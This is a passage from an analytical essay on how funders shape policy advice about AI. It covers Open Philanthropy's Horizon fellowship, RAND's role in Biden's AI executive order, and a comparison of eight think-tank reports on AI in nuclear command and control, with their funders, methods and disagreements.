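The best-known dispute over donor influence concerns AI. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The donor paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped to create in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts Horizon's seed money at $2.9 million. Some fellows worked for three senators leading on AI legislation, and others went to the Pentagon, the State Department, RAND and Georgetown's CSET.

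Critics told Politico that the fellows would distract from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

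Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. The senators' offices said the senators made the decisions. But Politico found an August 2022 document saying the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said candidates needn't share any particular worldview. The document weakens the claim that beliefs played no part in selection, but Politico identified no bill provision that a fellow had written for the donor.

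#### RAND and the executive order

RAND's case is more substantial because its staff helped write government policy. On 19 April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed several contacts a proposal to license advanced AI systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

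RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that Alstott had wanted this because the document wasn't final. He added that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". Those guidelines may work well for reports, but a draft that goes to 40 congressional staff members without RAND's name on it hasn't gone through the last safeguards, publication and naming the funder. Such a draft may also influence a law more than a finished report would. RAND also says that it doesn't advocate specific policies, which is hard to reconcile with a licensing proposal, even if its author was acting on his own.

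On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Its fourth section required companies to report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models, and covered the danger that AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the commerce committee, asked RAND about its role in the order in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited a later Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the fourth section. He also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony in September 2023. According to Cruz, RAND described its part as initial recommendations for some provisions.

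Cruz's letter is partisan, and he spends much of it accusing the Biden administration of censorship. Even so, the claim that RAND influenced the order is better supported than most claims of this kind. The White House received RAND's advice before it issued the order, and the content matches if Cruz has compared the texts fairly. It is less clear whether the White House would have written something similar anyway. It had already obtained voluntary promises of safety testing from leading AI companies in July 2023, and it chose to require reports rather than the licences Alstott had proposed in April.

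It is much harder to show that Open Philanthropy influenced RAND's advice. Matheny was working on the security implications of AI at CSET years before these gifts, so they don't explain his interest in the subject. The donor appears to have supported him because of views and abilities he already had, which is what Egeland and Pelopidas mean by filtering. RAND can truthfully say that no funder changed its conclusions, even though critics are right that the donor gave one set of experts a larger voice.

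Critics also suspected a financial motive. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny joined a trust that oversees Anthropic in September 2023. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licences would protect the largest AI companies because few others could meet the conditions. Open Philanthropy replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden those companies and spare their smaller rivals. Either could happen, depending on where a law sets its threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, saying that it "looks like picking winners", which counts against a simple story of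 self-interest. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

#### Congress follows up

In December 2023, a bipartisan group from the House science committee asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology how its new AI Safety Institute would award and oversee research money (Nextgov, *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, 2023).

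In July 2024 Cruz wrote to four agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Axios reported that he asked for information about anyone the agencies had borrowed to carry out the executive order. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* explains that he inferred outsiders must have done some of the work because the agencies had completed all the required actions but hired only 150 people for AI jobs. His question was reasonable, but the numbers alone don't show who influenced the policy.

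Records of one such arrangement later became public. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, then at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

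Other donors have come closer to paying officials directly. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) relays a Politico report that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies and chaired the commission that proposed the human-control commitment for nuclear weapons.

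Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party had campaigned on repealing it, so RAND's part in drafting it probably didn't affect the decision. A RAND paper from April 2024, which Cruz quotes, had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider permanent legislation. RAND got quick results by helping to draft the order, but they lasted less than 15 months.

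### When the evidence is secret

Symington's attack on Eisenhower in 1958 depended on the claim that Soviet missiles had overtaken American ones. Secret photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no large Soviet deployment, but the government couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights. For three years the public heard a confident but mistaken claim without seeing the evidence against it. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had convinced American intelligence that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles.

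Classified advice about AI creates the same problem. If an FFRDC concluded that software could track most of a rival's truck-mounted missiles, the sensor data behind that conclusion would be secret. Only people with clearances could review it, and most of them work for the government or for organisations it pays. An agency can also release a conclusion that suits its budget and keep the evidence classified, and even an honest agency can't easily prove that it hasn't done so.

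Anthropic's nuclear classifier shows a mild form of this. The company published its test results, but a reader can't judge how hard the test was without seeing which questions the weapons specialists considered dangerous. Publishing those questions could help someone build a weapon, so there is a good reason to keep them secret.

Secrecy can also protect an analyst, as defenders of classified advice often point out. *Strategic Surrender* caused an uproar because senators had heard of it. A classified study of the same subject might have reached the officials who needed it without provoking a Senate vote, and its author could have written more frankly, since a public report invites caution. But secrecy protects the analyst only from outsiders. The client who commissioned the study can still suppress it, and then nobody else knows it exists.

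A second cleared team that works for a different client can check some of this work. The agency can also say publicly what kind of evidence it has withheld and whether other cleared experts disagreed. Both steps take time and require people with clearances, which few people who understand machine learning have.

### Reforms and their costs

The cheapest proposal is for think tanks and university programmes to publish every donor and amount, which Egeland and Pelopidas want the law to require if necessary. Officials would gain more from knowing who paid for a particular study, which a list of donors doesn't show. Some donors would give less if they lost their privacy, and others would find a way round the rule. The defence contractor's grant manager said such companies sometimes pay experts through public relations agencies to take a position.

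Readers also miss the disclosure when journalists quote a report without mentioning its funders. Egeland and Pelopidas note that disclosure can backfire too, for instance because an adviser who has admitted to a bias may feel freer to indulge it. The events of 1958 also make it easy to imagine a politician using a compulsory list to punish unpopular research.

*Unrestricted funding* lets researchers choose their own questions. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, an organisation that studies the sector, told the Quincy Institute panel that how a funder gives money matters more than who the funder is. Short project grants limit a think tank's agenda even when they come from many sources. In her organisation's survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries, only 18 per cent had core funding, meaning money for the institution as a whole. Donors hesitate to give core funding because they can't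 tell what they are paying for. Terán Valdez warned that it may also make a think tank slower to adapt, and it gives more power to whoever runs the institution. The gifts that Matheny could spend at his discretion were close to unrestricted funding, but they still led to accusations of donor influence.

A think tank with several funders can more easily survive losing one. Most think tanks in the same survey got 30 per cent or less of their money from any single donor, but a fifth got at least 80 per cent from one. Each additional funder adds applications, reports and expectations. Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed one analyst who felt freer with several donors and another who said that the donors' conflicting interests had reduced the work to a banal consensus. Having several funders also brings little benefit if they share an outlook and consult one another, as the main nuclear donors do.

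A stricter course is to refuse money from anyone with a stake in the answer. Pelopidas's research programme in Paris takes no money from weapons makers, the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states or disarmament campaigners. The European Research Council, a public body, paid for his study with Egeland. An American FFRDC that adopted this rule would have to give up its sponsor and the classified data that make its advice worth having. A speaker on a Carnegie Endowment podcast described the dilemma as how to be both independent and relevant, and cited RAND's early work on deterrence, which the government largely paid for, as research that made a difference.

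Under Stretton's rule, fellows would not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an AI donor from paying for the AI expertise that Congress lacks. Zwetsloot would prefer the government to have its own permanent specialists, so that programmes like Horizon's were no longer necessary. Congress would have to pay for them and compete with the salaries at AI companies.

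Publishing dissents would show readers the objections of reviewers and team members, which they almost never see now. A report on missile-warning software could include a signed page from an engineer who thought the tests were too easy. American intelligence agencies have long recorded their disagreements in joint estimates, and Geist and Lohn did something similar when they described three camps instead of announcing a consensus. But the practice slows a report down, and junior analysts may not dare to sign a page that contradicts their director. A client who dislikes the findings can also use the dissent as an excuse to ignore them.

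## Judging a report: one question, several funders

Outsiders can't watch a peer review or read the emails in which a client and an analyst settled on a question. They can still learn a good deal from the published report and an hour of searching. Seven questions cover most of it:

1. *Who paid?* The answer is usually in the acknowledgements. It is worth checking whether a donor also sits on the adviser's board or took part in the study.
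2. *Who chose the question?* A client may have commissioned it, a foundation may have invited proposals on it, or the analysts may have thought of it themselves.
3. *What method did the analysts use?* Interviews show what the interviewees believe, whereas a test shows how a system performed under particular conditions.
4. *What evidence can a reader check?* Pick the two or three claims that the conclusion depends on and follow their sources.
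5. *Which options did the analysts leave out?* The missing option is often to do without the new technology.
6. *Who reviewed the draft?* An outside critic counts for more than a colleague.
7. *Does the conclusion go against the funder's interest or known view?* If it does, the funder probably didn't dictate it. If it doesn't, little follows, because funders tend to support people who already agree with them.

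A report can reach a correct conclusion even if it has a conflicted donor and no outside reviewer, so the answers don't add up to a score. A bad answer to the first question is mainly a reason to spend more time on the fourth.

Since 2024, several organisations with different funders have written about how far AI should be used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so the question makes a good test case.

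### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 32 interviews

For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 people, including the director of Lawrence Livermore, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the author Cory Doctorow. They thank the Hess Foundation, Steven and Alison Krausz, and Ray and Meredith Rothrock for funding the work.

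Ray Rothrock, who has spent decades investing in technology and cybersecurity companies, is also one of the interviewees, and the study quotes his book on surviving cyberattacks. NTI introduces him in an undated interview as a member of its board and of its Science and Technology Advisory Group. Third Way, another think tank, also lists him as an NTI director in its biography, *Ray Rothrock*.

The idea for the study came from that advisory group, whose members worried that a human "in the loop" might not be enough if AI corrupted the information that person relied on. The board and the advisory group then discussed the study several times while it was under way. If Rothrock still held both posts, he could have helped to choose the question, pay for the answer, supply some of the evidence and comment on the draft. Nothing suggests that he changed the findings, and the authors deserve credit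 for disclosing enough to raise the question, but they name no independent reviewer.

The team asked its interviewees six questions, including one about risks and one about opportunities, and reported three of each. That balance comes at least partly from the questions, so it doesn't show that AI's dangers and benefits are about equal. NTI says in its summary that the study isn't a consensus product. The report lists everyone interviewed but seldom says who held which opinion, and "several" interviewees could mean three or twelve.

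They mainly argue that a president with full control of the decision could still make it on false information. An enemy might imitate a trusted adviser's voice, corrupt the data behind a warning, or use personal data from brokers to find and harass missile officers. One interviewee worried that briefings produced by a language model look so polished that a president might assume experienced staff had already weighed the contents. That worry applies directly to software that summarises missile warnings, and an agency could test it with real officials.

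Other claims are harder to assess. One interviewee described "digital decimation", a campaign planned over years to cut a country's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more. A 10 per cent loss would still leave nine-tenths of the force to retaliate.

Interviewees also expected more sensors and faster analysis to make warnings more reliable. Developers would have to train such systems on invented attacks. Shaw and colleagues suggest running several different models and combining their results by vote. Suppose each of three models raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, at least two will raise a false alarm together in about 0.03 per cent of cases (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). If all three were trained on the same invented attacks and make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 1 per cent.

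In an earlier paper, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, NTI urged nuclear-armed states to declare what role humans would keep or what limits they would put on AI. Shaw and colleagues treat such pledges as only a first step. They want Congress to create a commission on nuclear security innovation, and new programmes to bring technology companies into nuclear work. They don't recommend keeping AI out of any particular warning function, and chose not to study how AI might come to control nuclear weapons.

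The proposed programmes would suit technology investors, though many people without such investments would support them too. The case for a new commission depends partly on how well the last one did. According to the report, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised human control "as a result" of advice from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. That is a stronger claim than the former officials who described the episode have made.

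### The Federation of American Scientists

The federation has published at least four pieces on the subject. The most specific, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, is a memo by a fellow in a six-month, part-time programme on AI safety policy, and it names no funder.

The fellow wants the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration to agree on a standard method for assessing AI in NC3 and warhead maintenance. Testers would measure how often a model produces fabricated information, whether tired or distracted operators trust it too much, and how well the model and its operators perform during a cyberattack. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the method. That office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates work on the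 arsenal.

An official could act on this proposal immediately, which isn't true of most of the others. But the fellow doesn't say how many mistakes should rule a tool out, so an agency could complete every test and still buy a bad one. Strategic Command would also help judge software it wants to use.

The Future of Life Institute was the donor and partner for the February 2026 roundtable. It had also paid for a similar event a year earlier, which the Federation of American Scientists wrote up as *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). The federation drew five policy options from the 2026 discussion and noted that no individual participant had necessarily endorsed them. They include a ban on launch authority for AI, special tests for nuclear uses, and a rule against "function creep". Under that rule, an agency that bought software to sort satellite images could not gradually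 come to use it for attack warnings without a new review and approval.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the Joint Staff, wrote one of the two papers that participants read beforehand. He thinks AI would only modestly increase the risk of a false alarm, because the existing warning system is already partly automated, but he gives no figures. He is warier about the president's own tools, which now include the "Black Book", a binder of reference material for decisions that must be made in minutes. Putting the binder on a tablet might change little, but Long thinks each further step, from linking it to other databases to adding software that recommends a course of action, would probably increase the risk.

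The Future of Life Institute therefore paid for an event whose reading material plays down one of the dangers the institute worries about. This is mild evidence that the institute didn't control the content.

It was again both a donor and a partner for *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with over 300 people and covers biology and cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons. The federation treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and suggests that AI can raise all three at once. For "nuclear-adjacent systems" and other high-risk uses, it recommends stricter approval as the risk rises, independent review, logs for later audits, and tests with human operators.

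The question about missing options is useful here. The federation describes three views of AI: overhyped, powerful but manageable, and potentially beyond human control. It mostly sets the first aside, arguing that global risks are easier to see through the other two. That may be reasonable for a report on global risk, and it also fits the donor's outlook. But in NC3, the sceptical view draws attention to the ordinary danger that an agency buys warning software that doesn't work.

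### Two projects still at work

The descriptions of two other projects contain plans and some opinions, but no findings. With funding from Longview, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) sets out in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* to learn whether AI in these systems would make nuclear-armed states more or less stable. When IST announced the work, Longview's Matthew Gentzel said the research should look for uses that could "undermine or enhance" nuclear command, which leaves room for either answer. IST's earlier work for the State Department's arms control bureau had a narrower purpose, since it produced proposals for limiting AI in weapons.

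Firebreaks is a joint project of the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the project responds to a call by the Carnegie Corporation for ways to reduce the nuclear dangers of new technology, so here the funder set the broad question. Scholars of AI and nuclear operations will list specific safeguards, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the safeguards would work there.

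One partner, the Arms Control Association, has already made its views public. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argued that existing efforts to limit military AI didn't deal adequately with the nuclear dangers. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Association's director, Kimball (2026), calls for a formal commitment to human control, regular reports by military officials on their use of AI, and independent audits. A finding by Firebreaks that some use of AI needs no new safeguard would therefore be more revealing than a recommendation for strict limits, which readers would expect.

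### CNAS and Heritage

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) of CNAS argued that AI in nuclear operations could have "world-ending effects" if governments used it badly. They argued that it could also improve early warning and help second-strike forces survive, if it were used well and designed around the strengths and weaknesses of both people and machines. CNAS (2025) later published a longer report on how to strengthen both deterrence and stability.

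CNAS has received money from both defence companies and Open Philanthropy. A company that hopes to sell AI to the Pentagon would presumably want different conclusions from a donor that fears AI, so it is hard to say what "against the funder's interest" would mean for an article that describes both the dangers and the potential benefits of AI.

War on the Rocks, the online magazine that published the article, later asked its authors to revisit it in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), where they reported modest progress. They also pointed out that they had argued for a statement like the one the United States and China made in 2024, but so had others, and authors are not the best judges of their own forecasts.

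*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a short opinion piece by Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, names no funder. Peters rules out letting a computer decide on nuclear use, but wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how an enemy would react. He imagines using a model to predict China's response to an American strike with conventional bombs on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. The model might predict a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of an attack on Hawaii.

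Peters calls it irresponsible not to use such models if they predict better than people do. That argument depends on a condition nobody knows how to check. Suppose a model put the chance of a nuclear response at 2 per cent when the true figure was 10. Even if a government could observe similar crises one after another, it would need to see 29 without a nuclear response before it could reject the higher figure at the usual 5 per cent threshold (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Peters also cites the simulated crises from King's College London as a warning against letting AI decide, but the models there also had to predict one another, and GPT-5.2's opponents wrongly predicted that it would show restraint.

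| Work | Funder | Method | Launch decisions | Warning and decision support | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, memo | None named | One fellow's policy memo | A human in the loop is not enough | Useful, but errors would be serious | A standard risk assessment |
| Federation of American Scientists, roundtable | Future of Life Institute | Discussion among 60 people, two papers | Never AI | Better monitoring, possibly extreme risk in decision support | Clear limits and special tests |
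| Federation of American Scientists, *Converging Risks* | Future of Life Institute | Workshops with 300 people | Meaningful human control | Stricter approval as risk rises | Several layers of safeguards |
| Shaw and colleagues, NTI | One foundation and two couples | 32 interviews | A human in the loop is not enough | Better warning, but open to deception | A new commission and work with companies |
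| IST | Longview | Research, wargames and working groups | No position in the description | Under study | A lasting research agenda |
| Depp and Scharre, CNAS | CNAS has defence companies and foundations among its donors | Article and later interview | Human control | Better warning if well designed | Allow for human and machine limits |
| Peters, Heritage | None named | Opinion piece | Never AI | Use AI to predict enemy reactions | Build such models |
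| European Leadership Network, Firebreaks | Carnegie Corporation | Expert proposals and exercises | A human in the loop is not enough | Safeguards under development | A list of specific safeguards |

### What they agree on

None of them proposes letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Even Peters and Kimball agree on this, although Peters discusses how the United States might use nuclear weapons to end a war with China and Kimball wants governments to declare that the weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. The position is easy to hold because it matches existing American policy.

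Many of them also think that a human in the loop isn't enough, but for different reasons. Shaw and colleagues fear that the human will have false information. The federation's fellow fears that an officer who trusts the software will stop checking it. Kimball objects that governments haven't agreed on what the phrase means or how to enforce it. The first worry calls for better protection of data, the second for tests of operators and the third for international talks. An official who hears only that experts want "more than a human in the loop" won't know which of these to pursue.

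Even the word "firebreak" has different meanings. In the federation's list of options, it means a new review before software takes on a more sensitive task. Kimball uses it for an automatic block inside the command system. The Firebreaks project uses it for any measure that prevents the worst harms.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of organisations suggests, because their contributors overlap. Andrew Reddie, who founded the Berkeley lab in the Firebreaks project, was senior adviser on *Converging Risks*. NTI interviewed a researcher from the same lab and an adviser from IST. Peters quotes a 2025 warning by the retired general Jack Shanahan. The Arms Control Association published Shanahan (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, in which he insists that launch decisions belong to human leaders. Such contacts spread good ideas, but they can also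 spread mistakes from one organisation to another.

### What divides them

Depp and Scharre disagree with Kimball about how fast AI is entering nuclear command, control and communications. In June 2026, Depp and Scharre told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as cybersecurity. They said the department was more interested in AI for intelligence, planning, operations and office work, and had used it to support planning and intelligence analysis in Iran. Three months later, Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems.

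Both descriptions could be partly right. An intelligence tool from the war with Iran might later contribute to a nuclear warning without anyone calling it a nuclear programme, which is why the federation's rule against function creep matters. But the public evidence can't show how often this happens. An official with access to the Pentagon's programmes could settle much of the dispute, and should do so before accepting either side's view of how urgent the problem is.

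The sharpest disagreement is over software that advises leaders in a crisis. Participants at the federation's roundtable thought such software could carry extreme risks, partly because it might leave leaders less time to reconsider. Peters wants it to predict enemy behaviour in a crisis, though only as one input among several. Shaw and colleagues partly agree with him, suggesting that language models could quickly simulate an opponent's reactions and might find a compromise that no human had thought of.

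Funding doesn't explain this split well. The Future of Life Institute paid for the roundtable where participants worried about decision support, and Long wrote his more relaxed paper on warning for that same roundtable. NTI and Heritage see some of the same benefits in modelling an opponent, although NTI's donors are private individuals interested in reducing nuclear danger and Peters's commentary for Heritage names no donor.

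Political outlook explains more of the disagreement between Peters and Kimball, especially about remedies. They would probably disagree even without AI. Peters wants to fight and end a war without causing a larger one, so he looks for better predictions, while Kimball seeks talks and limits because he wants governments to rely less on nuclear weapons.

Differences in method explain some of the rest. An author writing a short opinion piece can make a firm recommendation, whereas the federation's staff had to summarise what 60 people said. NTI asked about opportunities and found some. Carnegie asked for solutions, so its grantees are unlikely to report that there is no problem. Funding probably also matters most in this last case, because a funder can shape the question without interfering with the answer.

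### Why eight documents can't show whether funding matters

Funder, outlook and method vary together in this group, so nobody can separate their effects. Heritage, the only conservative think tank, also contributed the only short opinion piece. If Heritage had run a roundtable with the Future of Life Institute's money, the donor, the format or the other participants might have changed its conclusions.

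There are also far too few reports to show a link between donors and conclusions. Suppose three reports favour more AI and three oppose it, and one type of donor paid for three of the six while another type paid for the rest. Donor type would match the reports' positions perfectly by chance 10 per cent of the time, because two of the 20 ways to choose three reports out of six produce a perfect match. A reader who tried five unrelated ways of sorting the donors would have about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match (1 − 0.9⁵).

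A lack of pattern also doesn't show that funding has no effect. If all the donors preferred human control of launches, or if none of them would pay for a study that recommended abolishing nuclear weapons, they would influence every report in the same way, and comparing reports by donor would not reveal it.

Someone else might have picked a different eight works. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a search with the chatbot Perplexity that found several hundred works since 2022. Among those not by or about the US military, and setting aside uses in arms control, the prevailing view of AI in nuclear weapons systems appeared mostly negative. Most of the eight works here describe benefits as well as dangers, so they may be unusually favourable. The chatbot's selection is not a complete survey either, because another user might get different results from the same request.

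For a proper comparison, researchers would set a rule for which reports to include before reading any, and search several databases. For each report, they would record who paid for the study and who funds the organisation. Other people would then rate the conclusions without seeing the authors' or funders' names. If 30 per cent of the reports with one type of funder favoured AI in decision support, against 50 per cent of those with another, the researchers would need about 90 reports of each type for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The several hundred works in the chatbot's list might just be enough, if most were serious studies with a named funder.

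Researchers would also need to know what the authors thought before they received the funding. They could follow the same analysts through a change of funder, or compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. They could count the studies that a client never released by starting from lists of contracts and grants instead of publications.

An agency with a question about missile-warning software could run a small version of this itself by giving the same question and data to two teams with different funders and asking each to finish before seeing the other's work. The agency would learn little about funding in general from two teams, but any difference between their answers would show it which assumptions to examine before buying anything.
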